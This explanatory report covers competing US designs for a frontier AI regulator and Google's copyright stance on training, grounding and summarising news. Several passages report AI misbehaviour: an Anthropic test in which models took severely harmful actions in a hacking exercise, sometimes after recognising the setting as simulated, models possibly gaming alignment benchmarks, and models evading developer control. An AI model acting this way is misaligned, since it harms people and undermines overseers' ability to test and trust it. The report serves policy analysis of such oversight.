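The way the Gemini incidents became public is also relevant to Google's case for confidentiality. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant labs by late July, a month after Google's June paper, so Google may not have known about the break-ins when it wrote the paper. But Google did not confirm them publicly until 18 September, the day the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google supports incident reporting in principle. If the rule had included a deadline, the FARO, and perhaps the public, would have learned of the break-ins much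 sooner.

### The trouble with measuring safety

Substantive audits would need reliable tests, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". One difficulty is that benchmarks saturate. Once most new models score close to 100% on a test, it can no longer distinguish a fairly dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and somebody has to build a harder one.

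Developers also often report a score without saying how uncertain it is. The imaginary lab's model solved 15 of 50 exercises (30%), and the limit was 20 (40%). Because 50 exercises is a small sample, the 95% range for the model's success rate on similar exercises is wide, from about 19% to 44% by a standard statistical calculation. The lab therefore couldn't rule out that its model would exceed the limit on a larger set, even with only an hour for each exercise.

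A developer can also change a model after a test by fine-tuning it, connecting it to new tools or letting it work for longer on each task. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities and Google believes these could undermine its earlier safety judgment. Google decides whether both conditions are met, and a series of small updates might never lead to a new assessment. Hassabis's plan would allow up to 30 days for testing before a release, far longer than the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular says is typical. The extra time wouldn't help with later changes, but retesting on a fixed schedule would.

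Measuring how a model will behave is harder still. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the lower rate doesn't establish what they would do if they identified the targets as real. Cotra raises a related doubt about published alignment benchmarks, because it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game them.

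Better access doesn't remove this uncertainty. Much of the private evidence METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. The professional audit firms Google has in mind for procedural audits can check records, but few could judge evidence like this. Moving to substantive audits would therefore probably require different auditors as well as new standards.

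Google sets no date for that move and doesn't say how good the standards would have to be. Since the science may stay unsettled for years, procedural audits could become permanent by default. But even without a complete standard, the FARO could start by requiring independent hacking tests, which Irregular and others already run, and publishing the margin of error with each result.

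## How the competing designs for a US frontier AI regulator differ

The White House, members of Congress and AI companies have produced at least half a dozen designs for overseeing frontier AI since June 2026, including Google's FARO. Nearly all would have someone outside a lab check its models or safety practices. They differ most on whether the lab could refuse the check and whether anyone could stop it from releasing a model that did badly.

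The table compares six of the competing designs. The Treasury plan was a White House proposal that stalled over the summer, the FRONTIER Act is the main bill in Congress, and the White House Accord is a pledge that six companies signed in September.

| Design | Who checks | Could a lab refuse? | Power to block or slow a release | Government overseer | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
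| Executive order, 2 June | Federal agencies | Yes | None | Treasury, the National Security Agency and others | None |
| Google's FARO, 25 June | Private auditors, at first working from documents | Unclear at first, perhaps not later | Unspecified | Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Federal government takes the lead |
| Hassabis's Standards Body, 14 July | The body itself, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Yes at first, later no | Later, models must pass to enter the US market; possible coordinated slowdown | Unspecified | Not mentioned |
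| Treasury plan, July | A body modeled on FINRA | Unspecified | Unspecified | SEC | Unspecified |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Outside auditors, plus licensed evaluators for the largest developers | No | Evaluators prescribe corrections | Commerce | Sponsors want uniform national rules |
| White House Accord, 29 September | The lab's own staff and an outside auditor | Yes | None | None | None |

### A voluntary review, then two sudden curbs

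The June order was nearly stricter. President Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May, with tech executives present, but cancelled because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, and other tech leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

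The review concerns hacking. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and several other bodies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that was bad at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help somebody make a nerve agent. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the developer of a qualifying model may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to let the operators of critical infrastructure repair weaknesses in their software before attackers can use the model to find them.

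Every step is optional for the developer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Trump expressly said he did not intend to create a licensing system. Some labs had already agreed to early access. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements with several developers, according to the accounting firm EY. But the lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported lingering fears that the voluntary system would later become mandatory.

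Within weeks the government used other means to impose the curbs on Anthropic and OpenAI that Thomas describes. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, its export controls barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release without an established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies considered the government's demands excessive for the safety problems it had found.

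These curbs are a big part of why rival companies began asking for similar things. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A lab could decline the voluntary review and still lose its best model overnight. Anthropic's negotiations took less time than the 30 days of testing that Hassabis proposes, so the length of the delay can't have been the main objection. A company can plan for a month of testing before a launch, but not for an order that arrives after customers have started using the model.

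The push for a regulator began before the curbs. OpenAI published its blueprint on the day Trump signed the order, before either restriction, and Hassabis had been lobbying for months. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented hacking abilities. The curbs were evidence that the government would step in with or without a regulator. By August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) was complaining that the administration "regularly" prevented releases on unspecified criteria. The two well-documented cases are too few to establish a regular practice, but the complaint about the criteria is fair.

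### Google's paper is not Hassabis's essay

Hassabis's essay and the June paper set out separate plans, though both recommend an industry-funded body under federal oversight and cite FINRA. Hassabis published his essay under his own name, and the regulator he describes would do a different job from the one in the paper.

The Standards Body would test models alongside federal agencies and the national laboratories, which have weapons expertise that AI companies lack. Hassabis wants it to test for hacking and biological threats, and also for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails, which are early signs of a model escaping its developer's control. Google's FARO would begin with attestations and audits of paperwork, and would examine the models themselves only after it had adopted technical standards.

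Hassabis also proposes that the body at first develop its tests in consultation with the labs, but eventually write its own and keep them secret. A lab that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, and the model's score is then a poor measure of how it handles new ones. The body would replace tests that had become too easy, perhaps every quarter.

For the labs, the largest difference is what happens if a model fails testing. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it to enter the US market. That would give the body a veto, which Google never proposes for the FARO. But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, and the labs would have an obvious interest in arguing that they weren't yet.

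Hassabis would even let the body coordinate a development slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. Google's paper proposes no such power. Under its plan, the FARO's board would weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A slowdown is also the kind of agreement among competitors most likely to cause antitrust trouble, so Hassabis's body would probably need a statute before it could use this power safely.

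Google is more demanding in one respect. It wants every frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it from the start, whereas Hassabis would only "encourage" good practices such as publishing model cards. In its first year, a FARO might therefore learn more about how a lab makes decisions, while a Standards Body would learn more about what the lab's models can do.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026, with a majority of independent directors. Google's proposal doesn't specify a start date or call for an independent majority.

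### The White House considers a regulator and chooses a pledge

Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar plan for an independent regulator, which would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. According to Bloomberg's article in Claims Journal, the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. Financial firms are worried about AI-driven hacking, and their involvement would distinguish this body from Google's, whose industry directors would presumably come from AI companies. Officials had not decided how to fund the regulator, what it would test or exactly what the SEC would do.

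According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models. The order had stalled by late August.

Sacks, who still advised Trump, had publicly criticized the thinking behind such a plan. In July the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivaled more expensive American ones. Sacks called this "concerning" and blamed it on America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models. The administration had long resisted anything like an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines, because it feared losing ground to China.

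Sacks's argument works better against the improvised curbs than against the Treasury plan. An unexpected freeze of unknown length is especially harmful to a company in a race, and the plan's supporters wanted to replace it with something more predictable. The argument is stronger against a later stage in which every frontier model would need the regulator's approval, because a slow or overcautious regulator could then delay the whole American industry. If the rule covered only models sold in the United States, Chinese labs could still release theirs elsewhere.

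On 29 September the administration settled for a promise. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it calls for:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
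- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord's audit arrangement resembles Google's plan without the FARO. Under the June paper's plan, auditors' final reports would go to a body outside the company, while under the Accord they go to the company's own directors, who owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. If an auditor found that a lab had skipped its tests for biological weapons, the signatories would have no obligation to tell the government or each other. However, the Accord's controls cover alignment and unintended hacking, both of which Google left out of its definition of frontier risk.

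Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. The signatories disagreed about what they had agreed to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks congratulated the companies on "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both readings are possible because the text allows for later laws.

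### The bill in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the most detailed of these designs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. They took it from the Great American AI Act, the broader draft they had published in June. The *FRONTIER Act* would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of frontier AI and would not create a self-regulatory organization.

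Its requirements depend on a company's size. A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Affiliated companies count toward these totals.

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework that met the government's minimum requirements, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed the framework. Google proposes the same kind of procedural audit but would let developers refuse it. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, although the developer could pay for the audit.

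As a second check on the very large developers, an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether each company's framework and safeguards were adequate. Google wants to postpone that kind of judgment until technical standards exist. Under the bill, it could start sooner because each evaluator would propose its own tests and methods when applying for a license. Evaluators could therefore use different tests on similar models, which would make their results harder to compare but might reveal sooner which tests work.

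Evaluators would have a good reason to be strict, because the government would have to revoke an evaluator's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An evaluator could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a proper correction that the developer hadn't carried out. Auditors under Google's plan would face no comparable penalty for missing a problem.

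The test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if the benefits went mostly to the developer's customers while the disaster harmed everyone. Estimating a 1% chance of something that has never happened is also close to guesswork.

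The bill has two gaps in its coverage. A developer has to exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold, so an independent lab that spent $5 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would not count as large. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so could not extend coverage to models like the ones Kaplan described in December, when he reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fell below 10^26 operations. Even if Anthropic qualified as a large developer because of a bigger model, its framework would not have to cover the smaller ones.

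The bill covers loss of control. It counts a model that evades its developer as a source of catastrophic risk if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer would also have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. This matters because a lab can use a model for its own research long before releasing it.

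The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", while Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's criticism that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, so a single fine would matter much less than the bad publicity.

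### What would happen to state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. Much of the argument about a national regulator is about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law.

The June draft would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper thought this language could reach all three frontier laws and put several other state laws at risk (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock, who works at a research institute on law and AI, considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would do more harm than good. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act still want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to The Ripon Advance's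 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But their bill would let state attorneys general choose to receive some of the reports companies file.

The FRONTIER Act would give developers at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If Congress preempted California's law on the day it passed a federal one, the state's requirements would end at least a year before the national ones took effect. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules took effect.

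The companies differ on how far federal law should preempt state law. OpenAI's June blueprint proposes "reverse federalism", in which states experiment first and Congress then turns what they have in common into a national standard, with the three state laws as the starting point. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that preemption should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate child safety and anything else outside the federal law's specific safety functions. Google says only that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security, which could mean either approach or broader preemption.

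OpenAI's version would set the national standard at a fairly modest level, although it sounds the most respectful of the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state proposals for frontier AI had failed and the more moderate ones had become law. If Congress copied those laws, the national standard would reflect what was politically possible in state capitals.

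### Where the labs still disagree

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares each of the three lab chiefs' preferred regulators to an existing organization. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block a dangerous model immediately. Hassabis wants a body like FINRA. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. His US-led forum would certify countries and companies, and those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

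Amodei and Hassabis differ mainly over who should hold the veto and when. A federal agency could use it from the first day, without waiting for the industry to trust the tests. But it would be open to political pressure that a private board might resist, and Anthropic knows better than any other lab what a hostile administration can do with its powers. Altman's plan addresses the harm that dangerous models built abroad can do to Americans, a problem Amodei and Hassabis mostly leave for later. It would also take the longest, because other governments would have to join.

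Anthropic's own draft legislation was milder than Amodei's analogy implied. Politico published it on 16 October, after Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, keeps an aircraft on the ground until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe. The draft also would not require evaluators to have a license, so they would lack the FRONTIER Act's main incentive to be strict.

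Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the bill already in Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Requiring a court's approval protects companies against another overnight freeze, but the government would have to gather convincing evidence about a model it might have had little chance to examine.

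On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested yardstick is Pachocki's measure, pretraining loss. Developers can track it during training, so a limit could apply before a model was finished, while most of the other designs concentrate on release.

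That is the proposal's main attraction, since a lab can do a lot with a model it never sells. Its weakness is enforcement, because Altman and Brockman describe an agreement among labs, and any one of them could gain a large advantage by breaking it. Hassabis's Standards Body could coordinate the same sort of limit with federal oversight, so the two ideas are more compatible than one might expect from rival companies.

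### After the midterm elections

In early December 2026 the United States had no frontier AI regulator of the kind Google or Hassabis proposed, and no federal law requiring independent testing of frontier models. The main arrangements were still the state laws, the September Accord and the voluntary reviews under the June order. The government also kept the export-control powers it had used against Anthropic.

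LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, where it had been in July. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were separately negotiating a safety bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Sources told Semafor that the main reason for the bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. The senators had hoped to introduce the bill before the elections. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements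 with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. If the report is right, Anthropic helped delay binding regulation after asking for it, though it could still want a law while objecting to this draft.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but doesn't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. A new bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Trump's position on a regulator in 2027 is hard to predict because he rejected one draft order in May 2026, signed a weaker one in June, let his officials freeze a lab's models the same month, and told the industry in September to police itself.

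## Which uses of published content Google says it should pay for

Google is willing to pay for material that its crawlers can't reach, but not for training on web pages that anyone can read. Its position is less clear on grounding an AI answer in a web page and on displaying an extract or summary of the page.

### One article, four uses

Suppose a local American newspaper publishes a 1,000-word investigation into lead in the drinking water at the town's schools. Anyone can read it online for free.

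Some months later, Google trains a new Gemini model on web pages that include the article. Google believes it owes the newspaper nothing for this. Roxanne Carter, who leads its policy work on AI and copyright, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in January that Google shouldn't have to license content freely available on the open web (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She said a model analyzes huge amounts of text for patterns and "is not an information retrieval system".

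If a parent asks Google whether the schools' water is safe, its search system can retrieve the article and ground its answer in it. Google says it is piloting partnerships with websites that are useful for grounding, but it hasn't said that it needs anyone's permission. In his August speech, Walker called grounding a transformative use, like training.

The parent then sees a three-sentence summary and a link to the article. Press publishers in the European Union, unlike those in the United States, have a separate legal right over the online use of their articles, and Google pays thousands of European publications to display their content in Search, including in its AI features. Google also pays some newspapers through a pilot program, but Digiday's *The Rundown* concluded from Carter's testimony that Google was unwilling to treat AI Overviews in general as a use it should pay for.

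The newspaper also owns material that isn't on the open web, such as a subscription archive and the full table of test results behind the story. Carter said there should "absolutely" be deals for archives and similar content, and that Google was already making them.

Google can also train on the material it buys. Carter said that deals with the publisher Bloomsbury and with Imperial would help get British content into AI training. So Google does pay for some training data, but Carter described the payments as being for access and told the committee that Google didn't need a license to train. In practice, Google pays if it can't get the text without asking, so a publisher might be paid for an article in a subscription archive but not for the same article published free.

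Carter also said a market is developing for content whose owners have opted out of training. In theory, the newspaper could opt out and then offer to sell Google the article it used to provide for free. But Google would have to want that newspaper's text enough to pay for it, and it has billions of other pages to choose from.

Digiday also reports a distinction between "expressive" answers, which name or link to a source and might earn a payment, and "non-expressive" answers, which don't name or link to one. This would be a bad rule, because Google could avoid paying by removing the link. Neither term appears in Carter's testimony, and Google uses "non-expressive" in the June paper to describe training rather than answers, so it's doubtful that this is the company's settled policy.

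### Training as fair use

US courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors listed in the Copyright Act:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the original work
3. how much of the work the user copied
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

Google argues that training AI on published content should not require payment because it is a "transformative, non-expressive use", which it compares to an art student taking inspiration from a walk through a gallery. It also argues that the test in copyright law should be whether a particular output copies an existing work, regardless of how the output was produced.

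The first premise concerns the first factor. A use is transformative if it has a new purpose or character. It is non-expressive if the copier wants information about a text, such as which words tend to follow others, and doesn't pass the author's writing on to readers. Google won the leading case on this kind of copying, *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which a federal appeals court in New York let it scan millions of books so that people could search them and see short snippets.

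Two federal judges in San Francisco extended similar reasoning to generative AI in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors whose books were used to train Claude, Judge William Alsup called that training "exceedingly transformative". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors over the Llama models, Judge Vince Chhabria also considered the training highly transformative, but thought its effect on the market mattered more.

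The usual objection is that Google Books helped people find books, whereas Gemini generates text that people may read instead of the books. The US Copyright Office raised another objection in its pre-publication report on AI training, released in May 2025, arguing that language models learn how authors choose and arrange their words, which is what copyright protects.

Developers want well-written text partly because it teaches a model to write well, so they are partly after the expression itself. This weakens the description of training as "non-expressive" more than the description of it as "transformative". But a model that has learned the general habits of good prose from millions of writers hasn't necessarily taken any one writer's expression.

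The gallery comparison is weaker. An art student only looks at the paintings, while Google has to copy every page before training on it. A student who photocopied a whole textbook to learn from it might well infringe copyright, even though learning is a good purpose. The scale is also different. Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, and Chhabria replied that no schoolchild can help a single user produce countless competing works. Google is right that people may freely learn from what they see, but that freedom developed when learning was slow and each person could produce only a limited amount.

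The second factor somewhat favors Google on news, because copyright protects factual writing less strongly than fiction. The third seems to count against Google because training copies entire articles, but a court may accept this if the purpose requires it and little of the text reaches the public. In the 2025 trial court ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judge held that this factor depends on how much the copier makes "accessible to a public", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

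### Judging outputs instead of inputs

Google's third premise, that only outputs matter, would settle most disputes about training in its favor, because a model's sentences usually don't match any one source. But the Copyright Act gives authors control over copying itself. Google makes a copy when it stores an article on its servers, whether or not Gemini ever repeats a sentence from it. Google needs fair use to excuse that copy, so it can't take the premise for granted.

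In *Ross*, a startup called Ross Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers and trained it on about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with several passages from court opinions. The memo writers had taken many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. But Ross's users saw only passages from the opinions, which nobody owns, so Ross would have won easily if courts judged only outputs.

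On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross. It held that the copying was unfair because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). The court treated training as an "intermediate step" toward the competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*.

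*Bartz* was also about inputs, since the authors didn't claim that Claude's answers copied their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and Alsup held that keeping those copies in a permanent collection wasn't fair use, even though training was. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books.

For outputs that do copy, Google wants filters and a notice system. Erickson writes that Google's filters help stop models from "exactly replicating" the text and images they trained on. Google opposes using filters to decide whether an output is "too similar" to an earlier work. This is reasonable, since even judges find that question hard, and a cautious filter would block parodies and coincidental similarities.

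Google would instead remove infringing outputs after rights holders report them. American websites have handled users' uploads this way since 1998. When somebody posts a pirated film, the studio sends a notice with the address of the page, and the website avoids liability for the upload if it promptly takes the film down.

The method works much less well for AI answers. If Gemini gives one parent a close paraphrase of half the water investigation, the newspaper will probably never see it and has no public page to report. Deleting that answer wouldn't stop the model from writing a similar one for someone else. The 1998 law protects companies that store what their users post, and it isn't clear that this protection covers text written by a company's own system. A notice system makes more sense for AI-generated pictures and videos that people publish on sites such as YouTube, where the owner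 can find them.

Carter told the committee that memorization, in which a model reproduces its training text, had been "very rare" and was now less common. When Baroness Wheatcroft said it was still possible, Carter disagreed. Google is more cautious in its June paper, where it writes only that safeguards "can help prevent" such copying.

### Market harm

Courts often give the fourth factor the most weight. Publishers describe three kinds of harm, and judges agree on only one of them.

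Everyone accepts that a chatbot harms publishers when it reproduces most of an article, because readers then don't need the original. Good filters would prevent most of this copying, so it isn't a strong argument against training itself.

Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey* drew attention to a second harm, market dilution. Suppose a small publisher sells 10,000 copies of a gardening guide each year. People then use AI to produce 500 cheap rival guides, none of which copies a sentence, and sales fall to 6,000. Under Chhabria's approach, the 4,000 lost sales could count as harm because the AI that produced the rival guides was trained on copyrighted books, whereas a court that counted only infringing outputs would find no relevant harm. Chhabria thought market dilution would make unlicensed training illegal in many cases. Meta won anyway because the 13 authors had offered hardly any evidence that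 their own sales had suffered.

The main objection to the dilution theory is that copyright has never protected authors from competitors who don't copy them. A gardener who reads the guide and writes a better one may lawfully take every customer. Alsup took this view in *Bartz*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that several outside briefs in the New York Times' case against OpenAI also attack the theory.

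Causation is another problem. If the developer had left this one guide out of the training data, the model would have written nearly the same 500 rivals, so copying the guide caused almost none of the loss. Copying all gardening books may have caused a lot of it. The Supreme Court has told judges to consider what would happen if a practice became widespread, which is a good reason to add the losses together. The Copyright Office also accepted dilution as a kind of market harm, though it admitted that the issue was new.

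The dilution argument applies less well to news than to gardening guides, because a model needs grounding to compete with a newspaper on today's story. Newspapers' best evidence of harm is the loss of readers to AI summaries, which mostly concerns grounding and display. It does little to show that AI companies should pay for training.

The third kind of harm is the loss of licensing fees. Publishers say free training destroys a market in which AI companies would otherwise pay them. Developers reply that this is circular, because a publisher loses a fee only if the law entitled it to one. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such losses. The trial judge in *Ross* counted them, holding that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough.

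The circularity argument gets weaker as the market grows. Courts in New York count fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and publishers can now point to real deals. This gives Google a legal reason to call its payments "access" fees. If Google said it was paying Bloomsbury for permission to train, every other publisher could cite the deal as proof of a market for such permission.

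Evidence of actual losses can also decide a case. In April 2026, the Third Circuit ruled that UpCodes, a website that republishes building codes, was probably making fair use of standards it had copied word for word. The law firm Sterne Kessler says the ruling depended on the standards body failing to prove that UpCodes was taking over its market. Ross had a weaker case because its lawyers conceded at the hearing that its product and Westlaw were, "at some level", the same to a user.

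### Where the law stands

At the start of December 2026, no federal appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. *Ross* is the closest case, but Ross's AI didn't generate text, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed directly. Jahner (2026) listed these differences from the larger cases before the June hearing, in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is much narrower and relies on competition and similar purpose.

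Neither 2025 San Francisco ruling has led to an appeals decision on training. The *Bartz* settlement, which Mills says won approval in July 2026, ended the authors' claims. In *Kadrey*, the authors asked Chhabria for permission to take the fair use question to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

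The next big decision will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling the New York Times' case and about a dozen similar ones against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked Stein in September to rule on fair use without a trial. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. Stein's court must follow the *Google Books* decision, which helps OpenAI on the first fair use factor. But the appeals judges in that case stressed that snippets were a poor substitute for the books, and the publishers say that OpenAI's products compete with theirs.

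Both sides can cite federal agencies for support. In a report that doesn't bind courts, the Copyright Office concluded that some training is fair use, but that commercial training on vast numbers of works to produce competing content goes beyond it, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. The Justice Department has since told Stein that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

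Google faces copyright suits of its own. In a class action by authors and artists over its AI training, the two sides were still dealing in October with a request by seven textbook authors to join the case and lead their own group (PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026)). In July, publishers brought another class action, alleging that Google had trained Gemini on works they had supplied for Google Books, Play Books and Scholar. No court had ruled on that claim when Southern (2026) reported it in *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*. If the claim is true, Google ignored its own distinction between public pages and material that requires a deal, because the publishers had given it access only for search and sales.

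Abroad, Google wants legislators to settle the matter. Carter asked the UK for a commercial text-and-data-mining exception, a law that lets companies copy works to analyze them by computer, and predicted that it would "turbocharge" deals for access. The exception might do that by making clear what Google is buying, but it would also remove any need to pay for training on public pages. The Lords committee concluded in March that the problem was unlicensed copying rather than outdated law, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). By May the government had confirmed that it no longer favored a broad exception with an opt-out.

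### Why Google might pay for grounding but not training

Google's legal position is weaker on grounding than on training. When the system grounds an answer about the schools' water, it copies a particular article and uses it to give the parent the information they would have read in the newspaper. That purpose is much closer to the article's own than the purpose of training is, and the answer can replace a visit to the article. The Copyright Office considered grounding less likely to be transformative when the system summarizes news articles than when it gives people links.

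Google still has a serious defense, because nobody can own the fact that a school's water contains lead, and a short summary with a link resembles the snippets in *Google Books*. The outcome may depend on how closely a summary follows the article's wording and structure. In November 2025, a federal judge in New York let publishers pursue a claim that the AI company Cohere had infringed their copyright with summaries that weren't word-for-word copies. The UK culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Lords committee that the concern was summaries people use instead of the original (Tobitt (2026), in *Google IP boss*).

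The commercial difference is at least as important. A 1,000-word article is about 1,300 tokens, or one part in 15 billion of a 20-trillion-token training set. If Google divided $1 billion equally among those tokens, the article would earn about 6.5 cents. Good reporting is surely worth more per word than spam, but even at a hundred times the average rate, the article would earn $6.50. Google would also have to find and pay the owners of billions of pages, and each payment could weaken its claim that it owes nothing.

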